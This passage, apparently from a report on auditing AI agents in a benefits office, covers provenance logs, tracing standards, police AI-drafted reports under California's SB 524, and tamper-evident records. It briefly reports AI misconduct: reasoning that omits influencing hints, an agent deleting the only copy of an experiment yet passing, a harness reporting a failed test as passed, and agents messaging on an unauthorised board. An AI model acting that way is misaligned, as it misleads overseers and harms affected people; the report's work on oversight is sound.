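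F ⊆ F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ Fₙ

Every required field must appear in at least one of the steps. If a required field appears in none of them, the condition fails and the result is "undecidable", a third outcome besides "complied" and "violated".

The office could log 400,000 events a month, or ten times as many, and still be unable to check the rule if none of them contained the approval identifier. Without that field, it also couldn't check other rules, such as the rule that no approval may authorise two payments.

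Nian and colleagues concede that the result isn't deep, and it depends heavily on the word "required". If a case had only one approval and one payment, the auditor could match them by case number without an identifier. She could also prove some violations with an incomplete log. If the payment started at 10:40 and the only approval came at 10:42, the payment broke the rule whatever its identifier was. The proposition therefore sometimes requires more than an auditor needs.

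It is still a good basis for designing the log. The office should first write its rules, list the fields each rule needs, and run the checks on a few invented cases, including awkward ones with two approvals. If the checks can decide only 12 of 15 rules, the office will have found the gaps in its log before the first appeal.

### The fields for one benefits case

| What to keep | Details | Why an auditor needs it |
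|---|---|---|
| Source documents | Every file as received, with its version and time of arrival | A corrected payslip must not overwrite the one the agent read |
| Extracted values | Each value with its file, page and passage | Shows where the 2,150 euros came from |
| Versions | Model, settings, instructions, rules and screen | The income limit or the model may have changed since |
| Tool calls | Tool, full inputs, result and time | Shows which income went into the comparison |
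| Failed attempts | Errors, blocked requests and retries | Shows whether a result followed a workaround |
| First recommendation | Its full text, before anyone edited it | Separates the agent's mistakes from the reviewer's |
| Review | What the screen showed, what the reviewer opened, entered and changed, and any reason she gave | Helps to judge whether she really decided the case |
| Final action | Exact letter, amount and start date, with the approval identifier | Connects the payment to the approval |
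| Delegation | The person or unit, agent and tool behind each step | Shows on whose behalf each program acted |

The agent's first recommendation is especially easy to lose. If the reviewer changes the income, the software recalculates the result, and the database replaces "refuse" with "award", the record contains a correct decision but no sign that the agent was wrong, so the office can't count the agent's errors.

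The software should also save what the screen displayed, because the reviewer can't be blamed for missing a warning that never appeared. The displayed values and the screen's version number are enough to rebuild the view. They take up much less space than a video of the reviewer's session and intrude less on her privacy.

A detailed record conflicts with the duty not to keep more personal data than necessary. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but don't resolve it. The office can reduce it by storing each document once, referring to it by number in the log and limiting who can open it. It should keep the figures that determined the result, because an appeal is about them.

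### A sample record

This shortened record shows 13 of the 40 events in the warehouse worker's case. The header lists the details that apply to every event: case 20731, agent run 88412, model version of 3 March, instructions version 14, rules version 5 and screen version 9.

| No. | Time | Who acted | What happened | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 09:02 | Applicant | Uploaded the March payslip, file D3, version 1 | |
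| 8 | 09:05 | Text tool, for the agent | Could not read D3 because the page was upside down | 3 |
| 9 | 09:05 | Text tool, for the agent | Rotated the page and read D3 | 3, 8 |
| 12 | 09:06 | Agent | Extracted an income of 2,150 euros from "Total pay", D3, page 1 | 9 |
| 17 | 09:06 | Rule program, for the agent | Compared 2,150 with 1,900 and found it above the limit | 12 |
| 18 | 09:07 | Agent | Recommended refusal | 17 |
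| 24 | 10:36 | Reviewer 7 | Saw the rule and D3, then entered 1,750 euros | 3 |
| 25 | 10:37 | Reviewer 7 | Saw the recommendation and the difference in income | 18, 24 |
| 27 | 10:39 | Reviewer 7 | Marked 400 euros on D3 as back pay | 25 |
| 28 | 10:39 | Rule program, for reviewer 7 | Compared 1,750 with 1,900 and calculated an award of 300 euros a month | 27 |
| 31 | 10:42 | Reviewer 7 | Approved the letter and the award, approval A-519 | 28 |
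| 35 | 10:43 | Letter program, under A-519 | Sent the award letter | 31 |
| 36 | 10:43 | Payment program, under A-519 | Started payments of 300 euros a month | 31 |

The last column lets an auditor trace the payment back to the approval, the corrected income and the payslip. Without it, she would have to guess from the timestamps which event led to which.

The record also shows where the mistake happened. The text tool read the payslip correctly on its second attempt and the rule program compared the figures correctly, but the agent passed on the total as if it were regular income. The record shows that the reviewer entered 1,750 euros a minute before she saw the recommendation, which is far better evidence of her own judgement than "confirmed, reviewer 7, 10:42".

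### Who acted for whom

Nian and colleagues describe a case in which one agent hands a task to a second, which uses another company's add-on to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. If the log records only the second agent, nobody can tell who started the task or that the software chose the add-on while running. Aegis has a similar weakness, because it records the program that made a call but not everyone further up the chain.

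In the benefits office, the chain behind the wrong income runs from the benefits unit through the agent to the text tool. The chain behind the payment runs from the benefits unit through reviewer 7 to the payment program. The agent has no authority to pay, so if an auditor finds it in the payment chain, somebody has bypassed the confirmation.

To record these chains, the office should give each agent its own account and each run its own number. If three agents share one account, the log shows only that one of them read the file. Every program should also pass on the number of the step that called it and the authority under which it acts. A signed token can prove that an agent had permission to act, but Nian and colleagues point out that it covers only the moment of authorisation, not what the agent did afterwards.

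Reconstructing a missing chain later is unreliable. The same research group developed a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so an auditor can identify which agent wrote which part. With all the agents' names removed, the method attributed only about 21% to 24% of the material correctly. Other methods attributed at most about 4% correctly, so no appeal should depend on any of them.

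Even a complete chain of records identifies reviewer 7 but not the manager who set her six-minute limit. The office should therefore also record its staffing decisions, separately from the case record.

### What PROV and OpenTelemetry can record

The office can use an existing format called PROV. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published this data model for provenance in 2013. It has three basic types. Entities are things such as the payslip or the figure of 2,150 euros, activities are events such as reading the payslip, and agents bear some responsibility for entities or activities. An agent can be a person, an organisation or a program, so the term covers both reviewer 7 and the AI system.

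Standard relations connect them. In the warehouse worker's case, the reading *used* the payslip, the figure *was generated by* the reading, and the AI agent *acted on behalf of* the benefits unit. PROV can represent where a value came from and who delegated to whom, in a form other programs can read.

PROV has no ready-made types for a lapsed approval, a blocked request or a model's instructions, so the office has to define its own for casework. The record must contain the steps as well as the evidence because, as Wang and colleagues point out, two quite different runs can rest on the same supporting evidence. None of the benchmarks in their catalogue tests the complete chain of provenance, so a buyer can't look up how well a product records it.

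OpenTelemetry is an open standard for following a request through many programs. It records each piece of work as a "span", with a start, an end and usually a parent span that called it. Its conventions for generative AI standardize the names of what these spans contain. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes a span for a call to a model that returns an answer or requests a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for an agent's name and unique identifier, which help distinguish agents.

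With these conventions, the office can see that the agent called the model at 09:06, how long the call took, and that a call to the rule program followed. But the text of the exchange may be missing, because recording content is optional and support for it varies by programming language, according to the software company TrueFoundry. An office that leaves content recording switched off could have good data on speed and cost but no record of the 2,150 euros.

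Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that the conventions were also still under development in May 2026. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search using only the new name misses older records. Later versions added spans for retrieving documents and more details about tool calls, but none of the changes Greptime lists concerns a person's approval. The office has to add its own fields for the reviewer, what she saw, the approval identifier and the version of the rules.

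The office can use OpenTelemetry to collect events while the programs run, and then copy the important ones into a lasting case record that uses PROV's relations. Engineers often delete performance data after a few weeks to save money, so the case record must not depend on it.

### Why stated reasons and reruns prove little

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the supplier provides this text, the office should keep it but treat it as model output, not as proof of why the agent acted.

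*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may differ, and quiz questions with planted hints are unlike benefit claims, but the experiment shows that a model's fluent account of its reasoning can leave out something that changed its answer.

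The agent may write that it recommends refusal because 2,150 euros exceeds the limit, but an old letter about a dispute with the landlord may also have influenced the recommendation. Engineers can test this by running the case many times with and without the letter and comparing how often the agent recommends refusal. If ordinary code compares the amount with the limit, as in the sample record, the problem doesn't arise for that step.

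Rerunning the model is less conclusive. A language model usually picks each piece of text at random from several likely ones. Engineers can set it to always pick the most likely one, but the supplier's computers may still round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they are handling at once. If two pieces are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one is picked, and the text after it may then differ too. The supplier may also have updated or withdrawn the model, and an outside database may return new data.

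If the office reruns the warehouse worker's case a year later and the agent recommends an award, this doesn't show that it recommended an award the first time. Only the stored output can show what it recommended then. Reruns are still useful for diagnosis. If the agent wrongly refuses an award in 97 of 100 runs on the saved documents, the office probably has a systematic problem with back pay. If it wrongly refuses in only three runs, the original error may have been rare.

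### Police reports without a first draft

Police departments in the United States have had to deal with reports whose first version is missing. In April 2024, the body camera company Axon released Draft One, which uses a language model to turn the audio from an officer's camera into a draft police report. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that she has reviewed it and submits the report, so she has much the same role as the reviewer in the benefits office.

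The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, examined Axon's manuals and records from police departments and found that Draft One did not save the original draft (EFF, 2025). The draft disappeared once the officer had copied the text into her report and closed the window. If the report contained an invented threat, nobody could tell from the record whether the software or the officer had written it. If she had generated several drafts from the same recording, nobody could compare them.

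Axon made this choice deliberately. In a recorded discussion that EFF quotes, the product manager said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and attorneys' offices, and that customers wouldn't have to worry about extra copies. A colleague argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft. EFF rejects the comparison because a Draft One report, unlike a word-processed one, combines the work of two authors.

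Axon is reasonably concerned about stray copies, since a draft may name victims and witnesses, but a department could store the draft in the same protected system as the report. Avoiding disclosure is a worse reason not to keep the draft, because it is most valuable when a defendant disputes the report.

Some departments had no first draft and also couldn't identify which reports involved AI. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office, which required a disclosure in each AI-assisted report, found more than 3,000 of them with a keyword search. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list of such reports. They had switched off the optional disclosure, according to Mother Jones' *Government documents show police disabling AI oversight tools* (2025), so nobody could study how they used the tool.

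### California's SB 524 and Axon's response

California's SB 524 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires a police report written wholly or partly with AI to name the program and disclose its use. The officer must sign to confirm that she reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft, which the law defines as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence", for as long as it keeps the official report.

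The agency must also keep an audit trail for the same period, but this only has to identify the person who used the AI and any video or audio that went into the report. Amendments narrowed the audit trail before the bill passed, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. PORAC, a police association, had objected that the original bill would have made departments keep every draft, interim and final version. It told KVPR (2025), a Californian radio station, that this would have burdened short-staffed forces and exposed them to broad liability.

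Axon has since added a setting that keeps original drafts. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026, revised 18 May) explains that the setting is off by default so that the software doesn't store drafts before a department has updated its retention policy. A Californian department therefore has to switch the setting on to comply.

| Item | SB 524 | Draft One, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First AI draft | Agency must keep it | Optional, off by default |
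| Versions during editing | No duty to keep them | Not saved |
| Notes the officer speaks or types for the draft | No duty to keep them | Not saved, though the log shows whether she gave any |
| Recordings used | Audit trail must identify them | Log contains their identifiers |
| Person who used the AI | Audit trail must identify them | Log contains the user's name |

A defence lawyer who has the first draft and the final report can see what the officer changed overall. This is a great improvement on 2025 and probably justifies the compromise over interim versions, because keeping every intermediate edit would add a lot of material and reveal little more about who introduced an error.

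Departments can choose to delete drafts automatically along with the recordings they are based on. If a recording expires before the report does, the draft is deleted too soon to comply with SB 524, so Axon advises departments in that position to leave automatic deletion off. Axon also warns that when a department partly seals an incident, redacting the report deletes the original draft unless someone has downloaded it first.

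Axon's log is better than many in that it records blocked requests as well as successful ones. Departments can block Draft One for certain incidents, such as those involving a felony charge. The log keeps the incident type and charge level of each request, so a supervisor can see if an officer was blocked, changed the incident type and then got a draft.

The log of signatures has a gap, however. Officers who transfer a draft into another company's records system can copy up to half of it, 250 characters at a time, before they have to sign. That text can therefore reach a report without the signature that is supposed to show review. The benefits office should check for similar gaps, such as whether a reviewer can paste the agent's letter into an ordinary email without signing.

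Courts have begun to ask for this evidence. According to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*, the lawyer Eric Atstupenas advised departments at a police chiefs' conference in 2026 to be ready to show who wrote a report, whether anyone reviewed it and how it was produced. Two orders by a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona, illustrate the risk. According to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, the commissioner, Daniel Fenzel, found probable cause for some charges after an arrest in November 2026. He gave the evidence limited weight because he had little information about how much the AI tool, Draft One, had contributed, even though the officer had included a signed disclosure.

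In a drunk-driving case, Fenzel found no probable cause and released the suspect. The officer had used another tool, Truleo, and the report stated that all facts came from the officer's own account. Fenzel objected that the report did not include that account, so he couldn't tell what the AI had written. Gilbert's police department, which made the November arrest, said it knew of no other commissioner in the county who had raised such concerns, so the orders don't show how courts in general will respond.

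California's law would have solved only part of the problem in the drunk-driving case. It covers tools that write a report from an officer's dictation, and it would have preserved the first AI draft. But it doesn't expressly require the agency to keep the dictation, which was the account Fenzel missed. The benefits office would have the same gap if a caseworker phoned the warehouse worker's employer about the back pay and the office kept the agent's summary of the call but not the caseworker's notes.

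## Tracing actions when there are too many to read

An appeal gives somebody a reason to read one case closely. To know what the agent does in all its cases, the office would have to read 400,000 events a month. At 30 seconds each, that would take about 3,333 hours, more than three times what the office spends on review, and require about 27 more people.

FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, lists this difficulty among the risks of AI agents in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), warning that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make outcomes "difficult to trace or explain". Ruppert repeats the warning for FINRA in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* and reports that firms are starting to put agents to practical use. His article sets no new requirements, so firms have to work out for themselves how to trace what their agents did.

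### What grows besides the length

A patient reader can follow a long log from a single program from start to finish. That stops working when several agents share a case. If one agent reads the tenancy agreement while another reads the payslip, their entries alternate in the log, and neighbouring entries may be unrelated. A case with 40 events has 780 pairs of events (40 × 39 / 2), and in each pair the earlier event might have influenced the later one.

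Delegation adds errors that belong to neither agent alone. Suppose the first agent needs the regular income but asks the second for "total pay". The second agent correctly reports total pay, but the request was for the wrong figure.

When agents share memory, the cause of an action can lie outside the case. An agent might save a note that payslips from a certain warehouse show regular pay in the bottom line, and other agents might use it in 50 later cases. Someone who reads one of those cases from start to finish won't see where the note came from.

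Retries leave several entries for what may have been one action. If the letter program doesn't respond and the agent repeats its request, the applicant may get one letter or two. Each system may also use its own identifiers, such as a case number in the office, a dispatch number at the printer and a payment reference at the bank.

In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR reconstructed an extreme case in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts that METR examined were spoofed, so the investigators could not assume that even the surviving record was accurate.

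### One case number and links between steps

The office should first make every program write the case number into every event. Some outside systems can't do this. The bank won't store "20731", for example, so the payment program has to store the bank's reference next to the case number. Some events, such as a nightly file with 300 payments, belong to many cases and need a list of all their case numbers.

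Every program passes on the number of the calling step, which links each event to its parent. A retry should keep the original request's number and add a count of attempts, so a reader can tell a second attempt from a second letter. Every night, a program can compare the letters the printer sent with those in the case records. If a letter has no case number, some program has lost the link between the letter and its case.

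Parent links show which step started another, but not what information the second step used. In the warehouse worker's case, the agent started both the step that read the payslip and the step that compared the income with the limit, so both may have the same parent. Only the separate note that the comparison used event 12 shows where the 2,150 euros came from. As Nian and colleagues point out, ordinary traces record what each step did, but somebody has to infer which other steps it relied on.

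*AgentTrails* (2026) describes software that infers these connections afterwards from chronological logs. It revealed structure that the raw logs did not show. However, there is no set of correct answers to check the inferred links against, and nobody has tried the software on very long traces or large collections. The office controls its own programs, so it's safer to have each one record its inputs when it runs.

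In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) built artificial workflows in which one component chose a reference to the wrong record. Later components followed the reference correctly and updated the wrong record, and a final check failed. Zhu and Pu then asked five language models to find the step that introduced the fault.

With the full record, the models found it in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. With only the fields that fit OpenTelemetry's general conventions, no model exceeded 0.5%, although all of them still recognised almost every failure. Nearly all their answers named the later, visible symptom. Removing only the content of decisions from the full record reduced the success rate to zero. Removing the provenance lowered it by 19 to 80 percentage points, depending on the model.

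These workflows are artificial, and an office can add its own fields to OpenTelemetry. Even with the full record, the same models found the decisive step in only 10% to 24% of 218 failed runs of real agent systems. They found it in none of them once Zhu and Pu had removed the content.

The links are less useful for detecting that a run has failed. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) added information about dependencies to programs that predict failure from the size of a run. For coding agents, the benefit was large when they adjusted for size in a simple way, but disappeared when they adjusted more flexibly. For customer service agents, a small benefit remained.

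### Starting from the consequences

An auditor usually begins by asking why a letter went out or a payment started, but logs tend to list events by time. The office should therefore keep an index of consequences: letters, payments, messages to outsiders, deletions and changes to the official record.

She can follow the links backwards from each entry. In the sample record, the chain behind the payment contains 12 of the case's 40 events, so she can read it in six minutes instead of the 20 minutes it would take to read all 40.

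An engineer can also follow the links forwards. If she discovers that the note about the warehouse's payslips is wrong, she can list every decision that relied on it. Without links, she would have to search the text of all cases from that employer and guess which ones the note had affected.

Searching for suspicious words is a poor substitute for an index. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 runs of agents that did programming, computer and science tasks. They found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. A keyword scan missed 77% of these actions. Some of the unsafe actions occurred in runs that completed their task, so an audit of failed runs alone would have missed them. In one run, an agent deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space and still passed.

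The benefits office could have a similar problem if the agent reached the right award but emailed the employer in the process. The program that sends emails should record "message to an outsider" when it sends one, so nobody has to identify the email from its wording later.

An index of consequences has no entry for a required step that didn't happen, such as a letter the office never sent. To find these omissions, the office also needs a list of the events that every case must contain.

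### Checking fixed rules in every case

Ordinary code can check all 10,000 cases every night, provided that the office can express the requirement as a rule about recorded fields.

| Rule | A fault it would find |
|---|---|
| Every payment names an approval that was valid at that moment | A payment under a lapsed approval |
| Every closed case has exactly one decision letter | A retry that sent a second letter, or a letter that never left |
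| Every document the agent used belongs to the case | Another applicant's payslip |
| Every message to an outsider follows a confirmation | An unapproved email to the employer |
| Every amount in the letter matches the approved decision | An old amount in a new letter |

The program should keep a separate count of cases it can't decide, apart from those that comply. If it can't decide 400 cases because approval identifiers are missing, the office can't assume that those payments were in order.

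In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested fixed rules and language models on a simulated refund desk. The desk's written procedure required the agent to identify the customer, look up the order, read the policy and check eligibility before paying. Mohammadi inserted one fault into each of a set of correct runs, producing 300 faulty runs with six types of fault, and kept 100 clean runs for comparison.

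Eight fixed rules caught every fault of four types, including refunds without an eligibility check, and raised no false alarms on the clean runs. They missed every fault of the other two types, in which the agent either looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy or added an invented promise to its reply to the customer.

Mohammadi then tried another rule, which required a particular order of steps and caught all 50 runs with the wrong lookup. But when a language model ran the desk, the same rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original eight rules had passed. Some of the 27 may have contained real faults, since the eight rules couldn't detect that type of fault, but an agent can also do the job properly in a different order. Rules for the benefits office should therefore focus on what must be true before a letter or payment goes out, and let the agent read the documents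 in any order.

False alarms add up even when each rule is accurate. If the office has ten rules and each wrongly flags one case in 1,000, staff get about 100 false alarms a month. At ten minutes each, checking them takes about 17 hours, which is manageable. If each rule wrongly flagged one case in 20, staff would get about 5,000 false alarms a month.

### Keeping every trace but reading a sample

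Rules can't detect whether a letter contains a promise the office never decided on, so people have to read some cases. The office should choose a sample for them to read but keep the traces of all cases.

This differs from performance monitoring, where engineers often store a small share of traces and discard the rest. A few thousand requests are enough to estimate how long a typical request takes, and it doesn't matter which ones. But an appeal concerns one particular case. If the office stored a random 1% of traces, there would be a 99% chance that the warehouse worker's was missing. If ten applicants appealed, there would be about a 90% chance (0.99^10) that the office had no trace for any of them.

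Some monitoring software waits until a request has finished and keeps its record only if the request was slow or produced an error message. This also misses wrong refusals that run quickly and without a software error. Rahman and colleagues found that the last step looked correct in 84.1% of the failed programming and computer runs they studied.

Sampling separately in each program is even worse. If the agent, the rule program, the letter program and the payment program each independently kept the events from a random 10% of cases, all four would keep the same case only once in 10,000, leaving the office with about one complete trace a month.

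Storage costs are a weak reason to discard traces at this volume. If each event takes up five kilobytes, a month of events takes up two gigabytes, not counting the documents, which the office has to keep anyway. Data protection law limits how long the office may keep traces, but that is no reason to discard them at random.

### How many cases to read

Auditors should draw the sample at random from the list of case numbers the office has issued. If they drew it from the log, they could never select a case whose trace is missing.

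About 2% of decisions are wrong even after review under the earlier assumptions, so a sample of 300 cases would contain about six of them. The harder question is what the sample can reveal about rarer faults, such as letters with invented promises. If 1% of cases had this fault, the probability of drawing 300 cases without finding one would be:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

An auditor who finds none can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the fault affects less than about 1% of cases. There could still be nearly 100 such letters a month. If she finds one, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

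For a fault in one of 1,000 cases, she needs a sample of n cases where:

1 − 0.999^n ≥ 0.95

This gives n ≈ 3,000. The formula treats every draw as independent, as if the supply of cases were endless. If she draws from a single month's 10,000 cases, ten of which have the fault, each case she reads without finding the fault makes the next one more likely to have it, so she needs only about 2,600.

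| Share of cases with the fault | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one, endless supply | Sample from one month's 10,000 cases | Reading time for the month's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 290 | 97 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,600 | 867 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 9,500 | 3,167 hours |

The reading times assume that reading all 40 events in a case's trace takes 20 minutes. A monthly sample of 300 cases is realistic and takes 100 hours. It can include the 200 cases that colleagues already decide a second time without seeing the agent's recommendation, as long as nobody opens the trace before deciding. A sample of 2,600 would take almost as long as all the office's reviews.

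If the auditors checked 300 cases a month, they would have a 95% chance of finding the one-in-1,000 fault within ten months. By then, about 100 applicants would have received a letter with an invented promise.

These figures also assume that an auditor recognises the fault in every affected case she reads. If she notices only 60% of such faults, a clean sample of 300 supports an upper limit on the fault rate of about 1.7% instead of 1%, and she needs about 5,000 cases to find the rarer fault. Seeded cases can show what share of faults auditors miss, as they do for reviewers.

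Targeted samples make rare faults easier to find. Suppose all ten faulty letters came from the 500 cases in which the agent had to rewrite its draft. A random sample of about 130 of those 500 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Other groups worth sampling are cases with lapsed approvals, long chains of delegation or blocked requests, and the first cases after the model changes.

The office must keep the results of targeted samples separate from its estimate for all cases. If auditors find three faulty letters among the 130, that doesn't mean 2% of all letters are faulty. Targeted samples also can't replace the random sample, because they depend on where someone expects the risk to be. Only the random sample gives unsuspected faults a fair chance of being found.

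### How well AI models find the faulty step

A language model could read all 400,000 events without tiring. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes human tracing as prohibitively expensive for long runs and prone to inconsistency. But so far, general models have been much better at recognising that a run failed than at finding where it failed.

Strong models struggled to find errors in agent traces on TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark, as *DoVer* (2025) notes. On 126 failed runs from Who&When, another 2025 benchmark, the best method that Zhao and colleagues tested picked the failing step 45% of the time, compared with 12% for random choice. *DeFA* (2026), which uses the dependencies between steps, reached 52.7% on Who&When, but only 17.2% on runs of 33 to 130 steps. The benefits office's cases, with 40 events each, would fall in that range if every event counted as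 a step.

Part of the difficulty was that Who&When contains what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, found that developers couldn't reliably determine the cause of failure from these records in at least 21% of cases. They collected 220 failed runs with complete inputs and outputs. Their standard method identified the responsible component in 65.9% of these runs and the decisive step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the system description, it identified the decisive step in 17%.

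Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models on longer runs. The best result for finding the exact step where a mistake occurred was 26.8% for programming tasks and 32.3% for computer tasks, though models that missed the exact step often came within three steps of it. The models were also unreliable at recognising whether a run contained a mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the programming runs that did. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of them, but its results imply that it also flagged about 55% of the correct runs. At those rates, GPT-5.5 would flag 164 of the office's 200 wrong decisions a month, along with about 5,400 correct ones.

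Newer models still can't reliably find the step where an agent's run went wrong. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and two older models. They restarted a coding agent many times from different points in its failed runs and measured how often it could still succeed. They defined the decisive step as the one where this success rate fell most. The four models named that step in only 7 of 188 answers. Models from different families chose the same step in at most 21 of 57 runs. The two newest models each reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, while a human annotator did so in one.

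However, the human did little better at finding the decisive step, marking it in 2 of 30 failed runs. The measurement is also uncertain, because Shen and colleagues could confirm both sides of the drop with their full number of restarts in only 13 of 47 runs. The low scores may therefore be due as much to the question as to the models.

The studies define the responsible step differently. Suppose the reviewer had missed the back pay. Rahman and colleagues look for the first mistake, which would be the agent's extraction of 2,150 euros as income. Chen and colleagues assign the failure to a later checker if that checker was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't, which would make the reviewer's approval the decisive step. An office that asked a model for "the step responsible" could therefore blame a different party depending on how it worded its instructions. It should ask for every step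 that contributed and let people decide who is to blame.

More specialised readers are promising. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model on labelled runs, and it located first mistakes more accurately than much larger general models. On Mohammadi's refund desk, a modest model that had to check each step caught every fault that left the reply to the customer unchanged, and it flagged none of the 100 clean runs. When the same model saw only the request and the reply, it flagged 33 of the clean runs. But even when it saw all the steps, it caught only 9 of 50 invented promises, eight of which used the same sentence about a voucher.

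Mohammadi points out that no false alarms in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%, which would mean about 350 false alarms a month in the benefits office. When Mohammadi repeated the test of the reply-only model using newer software to run it, the model flagged 23 clean runs instead of 33. An office should therefore retest its AI reader after every update, even one that doesn't change the model itself.

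### Checking a summary against the record

An AI reader is most useful as a guide to the raw events, so its summary must not replace them. *LEDGER* (2026) describes a prototype for coding agents that keeps claims about an agent's work connected to the raw events. It saves the original transcript, sorts its lines into types such as messages and tool calls, and links each entry to the original line. The claims then refer to these entries.

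The benefits office could check its summaries in a similar way:

1. The model has to cite event numbers for every statement, and may answer that the record doesn't show the cause.
2. Ordinary code checks that the events exist, belong to the case and contain the names, times and amounts in the statement.
3. The code compares the summary with the index of consequences and lists any letter, payment, blocked request or failed attempt that the summary leaves out.
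4. A person opens the cited events for every statement that matters to the finding. She also reads a random selection of cases in full, including some that the model considered faultless.

The option to give no cause is important. Zhu and Pu gave models pairs of records that looked identical but had different faulty steps, so nobody could have known which step was to blame. They instructed the models to say so in such cases, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max still named a single step every time. GPT-5.6 Sol named one in 44% of cases, and in 14% when it first had to rule out other explanations. With that requirement, however, it also declined more often when the record did contain the answer.

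An explanation can be false even when its citations are valid. Suppose a summary of the warehouse worker's case reads, "The agent recommended refusal because the text tool could not read the payslip (event 8)." Event 8 exists, belongs to the case and records that failure. But the tool succeeded in event 9, and the mistake that led to the recommendation came in event 12, which has no error message.

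*DoVer* treats an explanation inferred from a log as an untested hypothesis until somebody changes the suspected step and reruns the process. The test is simple here because ordinary code compares the income with the limit. If an engineer replaces the upside-down payslip with an upright copy but leaves the extracted income at 2,150 euros, the result is still a refusal. If she changes the income to 1,750 euros, the result is an award. When the next step is a language model, she has to rerun both versions many times, as in the test with the landlord's letter.

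The office can test the AI reader itself by giving it seeded cases together with the originals they were copied from. If it flags 80% of the seeded cases and 75% of the originals, it is barely detecting the faults, even though the 80% alone would look impressive.

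## Protecting the record and testing it

Checks that use rules, samples or AI readers can only find what is in the trace, and the agent's own software often writes the trace. If that software leaves out a letter or changes a figure, every later check relies on a false record.

### Why a separate program should keep the record

The software that runs an agent, called a harness, passes messages to the language model, calls the tools and usually writes the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the harness.

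A record can mislead even if nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model had gaps, yet those 19 records looked complete.

Careful reading doesn't reliably detect altered records. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each and mixed them with the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. One language model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals.

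A second record worked much better. A program outside the harness's control logged every message between the harness and the model, every process the harness started and every file it changed. Software then compared the two records in both directions, using rules the researchers had fixed before the runs. It found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, though it revealed more of SWE-agent's real gaps. The test covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes, so it gives little indication of how often such a comparison would raise false alarms in casework.

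The benefits office can put a recorder of this kind between the agent and its tools:

1. The agent sends the recorder a request, such as "compare 2,150 euros with the income limit".
2. The recorder stores the request with its exact inputs before anything else happens.
3. It applies the standing rules and stores its decision to allow, block or hold the request.
4. It passes an allowed request to the tool and stores the result, or the fact that no result came back.
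5. It returns the result to the agent.

Only the recorder has the passwords for the tools, and the agent has no permission to change the record. If the recorder fails, letters and payments have to wait. The office should accept that delay, since an unrecorded payment is harder to put right than a late one.

An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry in it, so the office also needs records from the places where actions take effect, such as the printing company and the bank. In one of Dai and colleagues' tests, the harness reported a failed software test as passed, both to the model and in its own log. The log of messages to the model contained the same false result. Only the log of processes showed the failure, and it did so in all 11 runs where a failure occurred. If the harness reports that a letter went out when it didn't, the printing company's log is the best evidence that the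 report is false.

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the receiving service sign a receipt for each request with its own key. A bank's signed receipt for 300 euros would then not depend on the honesty of the agent or the office.

### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues rank records by how well they resist later changes:

| Level | How it works | What someone could still do |
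|---|---|---|
| Editable | An ordinary file or database table | Change or delete any entry unnoticed |
| Append-only | The software accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones | Change the content of an entry by getting around the software |
| Hash-chained | Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before | Rebuild the whole chain |
| Signed | A secret key signs each entry or batch, and outsiders can check the signature | Sign a false or rebuilt record, if they hold the key |

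The last two levels make a record tamper-evident. They let a checker detect later changes but don't prevent them. Wang and colleagues found that few of the agent systems they surveyed report any such protection.

### A chain of three entries

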